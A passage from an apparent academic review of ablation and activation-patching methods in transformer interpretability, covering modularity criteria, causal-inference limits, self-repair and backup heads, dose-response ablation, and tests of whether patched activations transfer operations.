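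Isolability also differs from specialisation. Lyons defines a system as specialised in a task only if the task covers everything the system computes. A circuit could be isolable for agreement and still perform other tasks, and deleting it would then impair the network's performance on them.

In *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, the psychologist Saul Sternberg (2003) counts two subprocesses of one task, A and B, as modules if and only if each can change independently of the other. To show this, a researcher needs two experimental factors, one that influences A but not B and one that influences B but not A.

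One of Sternberg's examples comes from Osman and colleagues. Participants chose which hand to use based on a symbol's position, and decided whether to respond at all based on whether it was a letter or a digit. The researchers timed the two decisions separately, using electrical activity from the motor cortex. An awkward pairing of positions with hands delayed the choice of hand by 121 milliseconds and the decision to respond by only 3. Making letters and digits harder to tell apart delayed the decision to respond by 43 milliseconds and the choice of hand by only 2.5. Sternberg warns against treating such a small effect as zero. With six participants, the delay measured at 2.5 milliseconds could really be as long as 15.

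Each of these timings is what Sternberg calls a pure measure, because it reflects only one subprocess. If both subprocesses contribute to the same measure, the researcher must also know how their contributions combine. A transformer's final score for a word is such a composite measure. In a hypothetical example, factor F adds 2 to the score of the right answer, relative to the only wrong one, and factor G adds 1 through a different subprocess.

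| Factors present | Difference in scores | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 50% |
| F | 2 | 88% |
| G | 1 | 73% |
| Both | 3 | 95% |

F adds 2 to the score with or without G. But it raises the probability by 38 percentage points without G and only 22 with it, so the subprocesses seem to interact when they don't. Sternberg points out that wrongly assuming that contributions add together can hide selective influence in this way.

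He considers comparisons between tasks less informative. Merabet and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt parts of the brain and then asked people to judge patterns of dots by touch. Disrupting the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, reduced sensitivity to roughness by 21% and to the distance between dots by 5%. Disrupting the occipital cortex, which processes vision, reduced sensitivity to roughness by 2% and to distance by 16%. This is a double dissociation between tasks, but each judgement may involve moving the fingers, forming an impression, picking out the relevant dimension and turning it into a number. At least one of these steps must depend on different regions in the two tasks, but the result doesn't show which, or whether either task divides into such steps. Most ablation experiments on language models also compare tasks, so a double dissociation between arithmetic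 and grammatical agreement wouldn't answer these questions either.

The four conditions call for different experiments:

| Condition | What it requires | Test in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Dissociability | Damage to either system can spare the other | Ablate parts of A and measure B, then the reverse |
| Functional independence | S could do its work if O did nothing | Silence O, supply S's usual inputs by hand and check what S does |
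| Isolability | S could do its work if nothing else did any | Silence everything except S, supply its inputs and check what it does |
| Separate modifiability | Each subprocess can change while the other stays the same | Find two changes to the prompt or activations that each affect one subprocess only |

Only the first is the usual ablation experiment. The second and third also require researchers to insert activity, and the fourth doesn't require any damage.

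### Average effects and single prompts

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that researchers often draw counterfactual conclusions from evidence of a weaker kind. They use a ladder of three rungs devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

1. Association: do certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses?
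2. Intervention: does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
3. Counterfactual: on one particular prompt, where the model gave a harmful answer, what change to the activations would have made it refuse?

Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues place ablation and patching on the second rung, because these experiments usually show that replacing a set of activations S changes the model's output on average over the prompts tested. To say that S was necessary is a claim on the third rung. It means that for a particular prompt x₀,

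output on x₀ with S set to zero ≠ output on x₀ as it was.

Average accuracy can make a capability seem untouched by an ablation that changed many individual answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 arithmetic questions right, and an ablation makes 20 of its right answers wrong and 20 of its wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 60%, even though the ablation changed whether the model was right on 40 questions.

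Researchers can run the same prompt twice, once with the network intact and once with the ablation. The scores depend only on the prompt, the weights and the edit, so the second run shows what would have happened under the ablation, and the two runs are enough to check the inequality above. Doctors have to compare groups of patients instead, because a patient who took a drug and recovered cannot go back and not take it.

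This reply is right for claims about activations on a tested prompt. Joshi and colleagues say that necessity requires a structural model, which specifies how each variable depends on the others and what stays fixed. A neural network's code and weights completely specify the dependencies, but researchers must still choose what stays fixed. They can let later layers react to the ablation or freeze them at their original activations. Either choice answers a counterfactual question about the same prompt, but the answers may differ. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching in transformers coincides with a counterfactual.

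Chatbots usually pick each word by a random draw, so predicting what a model would have written after an ablation also requires choosing between a new draw and the original one. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 60% and "is" 40%, and happens to write "are". An ablation then lowers the probability of "are" to 45%. With a new draw, the model would write "are" again 45% of the time. With the original draw, it would do so 75% of the time if draws from 0 to 0.6 produced "are" before the ablation and draws from 0 to 0.45 do so after it, because 0.45/0.6 is 75%.

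The two answers are consistent. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) requires individual counterfactual outcomes to average out to the intervention's effect on the whole population. Here, 60% of cases began with "are", 75% of those keep it, and none of the others switch to it, so the overall rate is 45%. Researchers control the random draws, so they can calculate either answer. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) also supports the reply. It shows that a language model's probabilities take the same form on all three rungs, at least when conditioning only on the starting variable, although they mean different things.

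Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They classified the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the figure reflects wording more than what the researchers believed. Researchers could close some of the gaps between claims and evidence by reporting results for each prompt as well as the average. Rerunning the experiments cannot show what would happen on prompts that nobody has tried, or that a circuit is the only one that could produce the behaviour.

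### From activations to a named ability

Rerunning a prompt with certain activations removed shows what the model would have done without them, but a separability claim is about what it would have done without an ability, such as arithmetic or knowing how to build a weapon. Researchers still have to show that removing those activations removes that ability and nothing else. The objection by Joshi and colleagues is strongest against this step.

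*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) traces some of the confusion to the word "feature", which can mean either something inside the network, such as a direction, or what the direction stands for in the world, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first a vehicle and the second its content. An ablation removes a vehicle, but researchers usually state their conclusion in terms of its content.

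Suppose that in a researcher's test set, every arithmetic question contains digits and no other question does. Setting a group of neurons to zero makes the model fail all the arithmetic questions and leaves its other answers unchanged. The researcher reruns every prompt, so the effect on each one is known. But the results would be the same whether the neurons were for adding or for reading digits. To tell which, the researcher needs sums written in words and questions that contain digits but no sums, such as a request to copy out 4,917. If the model can still do the sums in words but fails the questions with digits, the ablation removed the ability to read digits. Arithmetic may be intact, in which case the experiment did not test how the model behaves without it.

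Joshi and colleagues describe this as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence can rule out the alternative answers. If a text's sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no amount of that data will show which of the two a direction represents. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. In some models, Tsvilodub and colleagues' ablations of units for theory of mind also harmed entity tracking, so the label "theory of mind" may be too narrow for those units.

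*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that tests such labels directly. Researchers write a simple causal model with named variables. For subject-verb agreement, it might have one variable, whether the subject is singular or plural, which determines the verb. They then change the variable in the causal model and make the matching swap in the network. If the variable accurately summarizes what the component does, both changes have the same effect on the output. For example, setting the variable to plural makes the causal model produce "are", so patching the component with its activation from a sentence with a plural subject should make the network produce "are" too.

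This is a stronger test than a fall in accuracy, because it requires predicting which answer the network will give. The result still depends on the choice of altered inputs. If every plural sentence also mentioned people, the labels "plural" and "about people" would pass equally well. Patching between prompts of different kinds can help distinguish them.

An engineer might reply that the right name doesn't matter as long as the model stops doing the harmful thing and keeps doing the useful ones. Neel Nanda and others similarly argue for judging work on a network's internals by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that such success is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in use. In the example with digits, an engineer who believed the ablation had removed arithmetic would release a model that can still add numbers written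 in words. The engineer needs to test the explanations that predict different behaviour after release, but doesn't need a complete account of what each neuron represents.

### Whether one ability could have been learned without the other

All the counterfactuals so far concern a network that has finished training. Deleting agreement after training does not show whether the network could have learned arithmetic without ever learning agreement. Similarly, a child may learn that 3 + 4 = 7 by counting on their fingers and later remember the answer. If they lost the ability to count as an adult, they might still know the sum, but that would not show that they could have learned it without counting.

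The reverse can happen too. A network trained on two abilities might use one set of neurons for both, so that any ablation harms both, although a network trained on either ability alone would have learned it without difficulty. The two questions have four possible combinations of answers:

| | B survives when researchers ablate A | B fails when researchers ablate A |
|---|---|---|
| A network can learn B without A | B needs A neither for learning nor for use | The trained network relies on A for B, though another could do without it |
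| A network cannot learn B without A | A helped the network learn B, which no longer needs it | B needs A both for learning and for use |

Psychologists have debated a similar question about children. Some adults lose a specific ability after brain damage, and some children with developmental disorders have difficulty with what looks like the same ability. Researchers have often taken both as evidence that the normal mind has a separate part for that ability. In *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002) argue that this inference assumes, without support, that development can go wrong in one respect while the rest of the system develops normally. They call this assumption Residual Normality. In a lecture, *The clue is in the genes . . . or is it?* (2002), Karmiloff-Smith adds that adults' specialised systems for faces or language may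 be a result of development rather than its starting point. If so, a loss confined to one ability in an adult may reveal little about how the infant brain is organised.

In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan support the argument with a simulation. They trained a three-layer network to produce the past tenses of regular and irregular verbs. In one version, they removed 80% of its connections before training. In another, they kept all the connections but omitted the regular ending, the sound spelled "-ed", from the training examples 60% of the time, to imitate a child who has trouble hearing it.

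| Network | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections removed before training | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending often missing from the examples | 38% | 97% |

The two impaired networks show a double dissociation, although the normal network handles both kinds of verb in one system. The last network has all its parts and does badly on regular verbs because of its training data, so a selective deficit that arises during learning need not come from a damaged component. McClelland and Lupyan do not claim that the simulation is realistic in detail. They expect a real hearing problem to affect some irregular verbs too, which would make the contrast less extreme.

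Other researchers objected to this use of simulations. *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2002) argues that no developmental disorder provides empirical evidence for Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's claims, and that the available evidence supports Residual Normality. Müller (2002), in *Weak evidence for a strong case against modularity in developmental disorders*, rejects Residual Normality but thinks findings about the brain are better evidence against it than computer models are. A simulation shows what can happen in a network, but it doesn't establish that the same thing happens in children. The objection is weaker for claims about artificial networks, because training another network tests those claims directly.

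To test whether ablating capability A after training predicts how a network would do on capability B if it had never learned A, researchers could train two networks from the same starting weights, one on all the data and the other without the data that teaches A. They would then ablate A in the first network and compare how well both networks do on B. Because training also depends on chance, they would need to repeat the comparison from several sets of starting weights.

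The test has a problem similar to the one with altered prompts, because researchers have to decide what "without the data" means. Arithmetic appears in recipes and football reports as well as textbooks. A filter that removed every text containing a sum would also remove explanations, instructions and stories. If the second network then did worse on B, it might be because those texts were missing rather than because arithmetic was.

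A more selective method would keep the texts and remove only what teaches A, for example by replacing the answers to sums with random numbers. McClelland and Lupyan did something similar with their second network, leaving the regular verbs in the training data but removing the ending 60% of the time. The network learned 97% of the irregular verbs while getting most regular ones wrong. This is better evidence that a network can learn irregular verbs without mastering regular ones than any ablation of the normal network could provide, although the ending was not removed completely.

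## Whether the rest of the network stays the same after a removal

When a network can still do arithmetic after researchers ablate its agreement neurons, they usually infer that arithmetic did not use those neurons. This inference assumes that the rest of the network kept working as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the locality assumption and argued that it is probably false in general. The assumption follows from the view that the mind consists of modules closed to most outside information, so that losing one does not change what the others do.

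Suppose part P adds p to a network's score on ability B, and everything else adds q before the removal and q′ after it. The removal then lowers the score by

(p + q) − q′ = p − (q′ − q),

which equals p only if q′ = q. With p = 4, q = 3 and q′ = 6, the score drops by only 1, and P looks unimportant. With p = 0, q = 3 and q′ = 1, it drops by 2, although P contributed nothing.

Farah discussed selective deficits in knowledge of living things, in moving visual attention away from something, and in consciously recognising faces. Farah argued that dropping the locality assumption leads to a more plausible account of the normal mind in each case. In *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) objected that Farah had not set out the argument rigorously enough for anyone to evaluate it.

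A damaged brain also has time to change. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* describes two explanations for recovery after a lesion: the patient uses a different strategy, or undamaged tissue takes on the lost operation. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, reviewed classic studies behind the second explanation and doubt it. In an ablation experiment the network's weights stay fixed, so no part can learn a new function. Parts in earlier layers are unaffected while the network processes a text, because information flows only forward. Later parts apply the same weights to altered inputs, so their outputs can change a great deal.

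### Early findings on self-repair

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 Small that made up for the loss of other heads. They suspected the cause was dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model trained without dropout.

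McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the score of the word the model favoured. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

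A toy model in the same paper shows why a small effect is ambiguous. The first part of a network passes on its input, so x = u, and the output is y = x + f, where f comes from a second part. If f = −x, the second part cancels the first, and the output is always 0. If f is 0 while x = u but becomes u when x is ablated, the output is always u. Ablating the first part changes the output in neither network, even though the first part produced all of the second network's output before the ablation. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a part as unimportant because its ablation has little effect.

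Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They measured

self-repair = change in the right word's final score − change in the head's direct contribution to it.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

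One mechanism Rushing and Nanda identified resembles the cancelling in the toy model. An early component adds x to a word's score, and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. Ablating the first component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. Another mechanism is normalization, in which the network rescales its activations. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

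### An ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that ablation is a matter of degree. Earlier studies mostly compared an intact network with an ablated one. This comparison cannot show whether a later component switched on after the ablation or had been responding in proportion to the ablated part all along. Ahmad and colleagues therefore ablated the part by varying amounts.

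In one study, four models with seven to nine billion parameters judged factual statements as true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact, as they would if one put the Colosseum in Rome and the other in Paris. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core in the study, accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin, the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verdicts.

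Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner statement. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with any value v then amounts to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its original value and the partner's, where it doesn't push the output toward either verdict. A dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value.

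At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of later neurons and directions. They replaced each one's activation with its activation on the partner statement, where they had altered the core by the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution E supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. Between doses of 1 and −1, they found that it roughly follows a straight line:

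E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. For one neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B, own is −0.393 and γ is −0.398. In the intact model the neuron contributes −0.393 − 0.398 = −0.791, so it opposes the right verdict. Its contribution is −0.393 with the core at its neutral midpoint, and −0.393 + 0.398 = 0.005, close to zero, with the core fully swapped. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the neuron already opposed the core before the intervention, and the ablation only reduced that opposition. A researcher who compared only the intact model with the neutral one would see the opposition halve and might call this compensation.

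They call a direction with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

| Model | Later directions tested | Slope clearly not zero | Counterweights | Relays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| Total | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 |

Ahmad and colleagues say that the 68 directions follow the law, but they counted a direction as following it if its γ differed reliably from zero. That test shows that a direction responds to the core, but not how well a straight line describes the response. Of the other 13 directions, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed significance. The researchers chose the 81 directions by searching the weights for ones that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie", and the ratio of counterweights to relays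 depends on that choice.

To test whether the responses follow a straight line, the researchers fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the range of a direction's response, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. The test doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would do fairly well. A quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error, and joining the neighbouring measurements had about a quarter. The responses are smooth and roughly straight, but measurably curved. Beyond −1 they level off, and the line no longer holds for most directions.

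The effect can be large. On true statements, one neuron in Gemma contributed −1.42 before a full swap of the core and 0.47 after it. The law is approximate, as the fitted line gives −1.06 and 0.40 for these values. The swap made the core push towards the wrong verdict, and this neuron opposes the core, so it now pushed towards the right one. After the swap, Gemma's average margin on true statements was still positive, at 1.55 in a sample of 50 pairs. Replacing this neuron's activation lowered it to 1.08.

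A smooth response is evidence against a component that switches on only when the core's signal falls below some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues could also roughly rank the directions' responses by strength using only the weights, based on how closely each direction's input weights matched the core's output (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). But the same measure predicted the directions' contributions in the intact model about as well, so it does not isolate γ.

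These results cover only one task, one word of output, and activations within the range between a statement and its partner. Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out components that have almost no connection to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. The claim that compensation exists before any damage is well supported for many of the directions they tested, but it does not yet explain self-repair in general.

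### A search for backup heads

GPT-2 Small is a second test case because researchers already know much of the circuit for one of its tasks. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three "name mover" heads normally contribute much of this prediction, and Wang and colleagues identified eight backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main heads lowers the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

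Their method looks for heads that matter more after a removal. For a head u and a removed set S, the score is

effect of ablating u after removing S − effect of ablating u in the intact network,

where each effect is the size of the change in the model's output. If ablating a head has an effect of 0.1 before the removal and 0.9 after it, the head scores 0.8. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores 0, however important it is.

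After removing the three name movers, Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method using only the intact network and 77% for the best using only the network after the removal. The result also depended on which heads were removed. From 5,000 random sets of three, the researchers chose 16 whose heads were at similar depths and whose removal did about as much damage. When they removed these sets instead, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

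Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups were making up for the loss. They removed the main heads and froze the known backups at their outputs from the intact network. The margin fell 0.57 further than in the ordinary ablation, to about 1.72. By this measure, the three heads contributed about 0.85 to the margin, three times the 0.28 measured without freezing the backups.

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, whereas Ahmad and colleagues say that the response is already present in the intact network. The two descriptions can be reconciled. Suppose a head has own = 1 and γ = −1. It contributes 1 − 1 = 0 in the intact network and 1 when the removed part is neutral. Ablating that head alone would show no effect, even though the head was responding to the other part throughout. The real backups weren't entirely dormant, since their combined direct contribution was 0.57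 before the removal. It was 1.68 afterward, and it grew gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads.

Ahmad and colleagues applied their doses to the same circuit by altering two of the main heads. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The ten heads included seven backups, five of which followed the law. The strongest counterweight by far was a head that other researchers had already found to suppress the word the model is about to predict. These results support the view that the response was already present before the intervention, but not for every backup. They also depend heavily on the measurements from the intact model. Without those measurements, two of the heads were no longer significant, and a head that the intervention could not affect became significant.

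The evidence from other circuits is weaker. In 12 cases, Gong and colleagues compared their scores with the repair each head actually carried. The two agreed in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. They also used the method to choose heads involved in continuing repeated text in eight other models. Adding these heads to a circuit helped more than adding random heads in all eight models, but more than adding similar heads in only five.

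### Replacement values the network never produces

The dose scale also explains why different kinds of ablation can disagree. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Researchers who test both statements would deliver these doses:

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
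| Zero | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Average over a data set | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Activation from a true statement | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Activation from a false statement | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Setting the neuron to zero here makes it signal "false" more strongly than the false statement does, rather than removing its signal. This hurts the model on the true statement and helps it on the false one. Replacing the activation with the average leaves half of the neuron's usual signal on the true statement, because the average happens to be above the midpoint. Replacing it with an activation from another statement of the same kind changes nothing, and using one from the opposite kind reverses the signal. Three researchers who each used a different one of these methods on the same neuron could therefore report damage, little effect, or an effect that depends on which statement supplied the replacement.

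Averages can also produce extreme doses, because the formula divides by the difference between the two activations. If the activations are 3.1 and 2.9, the same average of 3.5 is a dose of 5 on one of the statements. In the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1. In GPT-2 Small, it gave one name mover a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8% of the pairs, and another on 40%.

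Even a replacement that carries no information can change scores through normalization. Suppose a network's final activation is (6, 8), which has length 10. The network scores the right word by dividing the first number by the length, which gives 0.6. One head contributed (1, 5) to this activation. Without that head, the activation is (5, 3), its length is 5.8, and the score rises to 0.86, even though the head had added to the first number.

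Rushing and Nanda found this effect in real models. For one head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the 2% of words where it helped most. Ablating the head reduced the number the network divides by for 91% of those words with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Another head was in the last attention layer, so only normalization could change in response to its removal. Zeroing that head sometimes raised the right word's score even when the head had been helping. They estimate, with many caveats, that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, but they swapped activations, which doesn't necessarily shrink the total as deleting them usually does.

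The final normalization divides every word's score by the same number, so it changes the margins between words but not their order. Researchers who measure accuracy can ignore it, but not the normalization in earlier layers, because that changes the inputs of later components.

Besides rescaling scores, an abnormal activation can switch on later neurons that are normally silent. In an invented network, neuron P helps with arithmetic and always has an activation between 3 and 6. A later neuron outputs 2 − P when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it normally outputs 0. The network subtracts twice this output from its margin for subject-verb agreement, which is normally 3. Setting P to zero makes the later neuron output 2, and the margin falls to 3 − 4 = −1. The network then chooses the wrong verb, even though P normally has no effect on agreement. Replacing P's activation with 4.5, or with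 its activation on any other text, leaves agreement intact.

Rushing and Nanda warn about such side effects, since training never prepares a network for activations that no input could produce. They did not measure how often these effects harm an unrelated ability. Averages and activations borrowed from another text can also cause problems. If two neurons are always at (1, 0) or (0, 1), their average may be (0.5, 0.5), which no input produces. A borrowed pair of activations does occur naturally, but it may not fit with the rest of the current text. A result is more convincing if it holds for several kinds of replacement, and Han and colleagues' ablations were selective with all three kinds.

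### Telling compensation from disruption

When other parts of the network compensate for a removed part, ability B can look independent of that part even if B normally uses it. An abnormal value can cause the opposite error, making B look dependent on a part it never uses. Researchers need different controls for the two errors. The table shows what would happen to B if they intervened on part P in three hypothetical networks, the second of which has a backup for P.

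| Intervention | B never uses P | B uses P but has a backup | B never uses P, but zero disrupts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set P to zero | B survives | B survives | B fails |
| Give P its activation from a B prompt with a different answer | B survives | Depends on the backup | B survives |
| Do the same and freeze the backup at its intact output | B survives | B fails | B survives |

Zeroing P alone gives the same result in the first two networks and wrongly makes P look necessary in the third. The second intervention reveals the disruption because the borrowed activation is normal for P while the network performs B. That activation must come from a prompt with a different answer, since patching tests only what differs between the prompts. Freezing the normalization at its values from the intact run separates rescaling from other kinds of disruption. When Gong and colleagues did this, their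 method identified the backups more reliably (98% instead of 94%), so rescaling had not created them.

Researchers have to find the backup before they can freeze it to expose compensation. They could search for it by running conditional co-ablation on prompts for B, with P as the removed set. Freezing everything after P is not a sound substitute for this search, because later components would keep the outputs they had computed from P's original activation. Most of P's contribution would then remain, which could be why B survives. Freezing only the backup can also preserve some of P's contribution if the backup passes on part of what P computes. Removing P and the backup together avoids this problem, but it also removes anything else the backup contributes to B.

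Suppose removing P impairs A, and B survives only with the help of a backup. The impairment is still selective, but the intact network does use P for B. If someone later removes the backup too, perhaps to weaken a third ability, B fails. Backups can also preserve the ability an engineer is trying to remove. For example, removing GPT-2 Small's three main name movers leaves 89% of the margin.

If the engineer intends to release the network with an abnormal value in place, the disruption that value causes is also real damage. In the invented network, setting P to zero would break agreement for every user. The engineer could avoid this by fixing P at 4.5, which removes all the information P carries about arithmetic and keeps the later neuron inactive.

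## What patching can and cannot add to a removal

An ablation can show that a network needs some part for arithmetic, but not what the part contributes. The part might supply the operation, one of the numbers, or a record of how the question is laid out. Patching can help distinguish these possibilities because each implies a particular answer. Suppose researchers record the part's activation on "7 + 2 =" and insert it while the model processes "7 − 2 =". The model should answer 9 instead of 5 if the activation carries the operation, but should still answer 5 if it carries only the layout, which both prompts share.

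Millière and Buckner defend interventions of this kind. They say mainstream theories set three conditions for an activation to represent something: it carries information about that thing, it influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the network can misrepresent the thing. Training a classifier to read a feature from the activations tests only whether the information is there. They note that one could also decode a word from the ripples its block letters make in a pond, but the pond does not represent the word. Ablation tests for influence, though its effects are hard to interpret when a network spreads information over many neurons. Patching can also test for misrepresentation, because researchers can give the network false content and see whether it acts as if that content were true.

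In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas studied how language models follow descriptions of beakers of liquid. In one text someone empties the first beaker, and in another someone empties the second. The researchers ran the model on the first text but replaced its activations for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding activations from the other text. Neither text described two empty beakers, but after the swap the model's continuations were more often consistent with both being empty. The effect was only partial, and the method failed on a network with random weights. Deleting activations could have shown that the model depends on them to track the beakers. The swap is evidence that the model represents each beaker's state in a way that researchers can change separately.

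### Four tests of the same attention heads

A part that passes weaker tests may still fail this one. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for such cases in versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with seven to eight billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times, with factual recall as a control. Quirke asked four questions about sets of attention heads:

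1. Necessity: does ablating the heads harm one type of question more than the others?
2. Readability: can a simple classifier tell from their activations what the prompt asks for?
3. Repair: after the ablation, does restoring their original activations on the same prompt undo the damage?
4. Transfer: do their activations from a prompt that asks for one operation make the model perform it on a prompt that asks for another?

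Quirke tested six types of question on three models, for 18 combinations in all. In 13 of them, Quirke found a set of five heads whose ablation was cleanly selective. In two, the ablation also did broader damage, and in three it was not selective.

The clearest example is Qwen's time arithmetic, tested with questions about what time it will be some hours after a given time, or was some hours before it. Ablating the five heads lowered the natural log of the right answer's probability by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on any other type of question. Losing n nats multiplies a probability by e⁻ⁿ, so a loss of 1.875 nats leaves about 15% of the original probability, and a loss of 0.486 leaves about 62%.

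A classifier could usually identify the type of question from the selected heads, with accuracies of 0.77 to 0.91 in Qwen. But accuracy was as high or higher with randomly chosen heads from the same layers, so being able to identify the question type from the selected heads does not explain why those heads matter.

The most important of the five heads is in the first layer. Restoring its activations at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, compared with only 6% at the answer positions. The model therefore depends on this head while processing the question, which is also when it must identify whether to add or subtract.

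Quirke then moved the head's activations from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt. The score of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, which more than triples its probability. The score rose even more, by 1.338 nats, in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the first rise doesn't show that the patch transferred addition. Scores also rose for answers in the wrong format. The head seems to carry general context from the prompt, which is not very surprising because it is in the first layer and receives the words before any other layer has processed them.

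Eight heads or sets of heads passed the first three tests, but none passed the fourth. Some patches had almost no effect, some lowered the score they should have raised, and others did no better than their controls.

Even the first test's result depends on how performance is measured. Ablating Qwen's five arithmetic heads worsened performance by 0.364 nats on arithmetic and by at most 0.051 on anything else. When Quirke counted exact answers instead, the ablation spoiled 10% of the arithmetic answers but 17.5% of those in one comparison group.

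### Whether the transfer test could have succeeded

A failed transfer is informative only if the method would have detected a successful one. Quirke checked this with a function vector, an activation averaged over worked examples of a task. Adding it to prompts that did not specify the task raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80%. But when the prompt asked for the opposite, the rate stayed at zero. The tests of attention heads also had to override an explicit request, so this control does not show that those tests would have detected an operation carried by the heads.

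For a second control, Quirke trained three tiny transformers to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit of the result. One of them stored the requested operation compactly at the instruction's position. Changing the activation there made the model switch operations 94% of the time, up from 4%. The most effective random change of the same size did so 33% of the time. The other two models had no strong record of this kind to transfer, so they could not be used to test the method.

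In another experiment, Quirke found a direction that separates plus from minus in problems such as (a ± b) × c. The operation was easy to read from Qwen's activations, but adding the direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials each way. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 10.9%. The experiment also had no control showing that a change at that layer could have worked.

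Quirke concludes that necessity, readability and repair do not imply transfer, but does not claim that the models lack a transferable record of the operation. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation type. It also covered only attention heads, so feed-forward blocks or larger groups of components could still hold such a record.

### A pathway that opens only during the patch

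A successful transfer can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input. The network turns the input x into three hidden activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first activation varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is 0 for every input. The third carries the input to the output.

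An input of 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch the second set into the first along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units. The two sets' components along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so patching adds 4/√2 times v, or (2, 2, 0).

| Intervention on (1, 0, 1) | Result | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch the first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
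| Patch the second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch the third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Patch v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Set the third unit to zero | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
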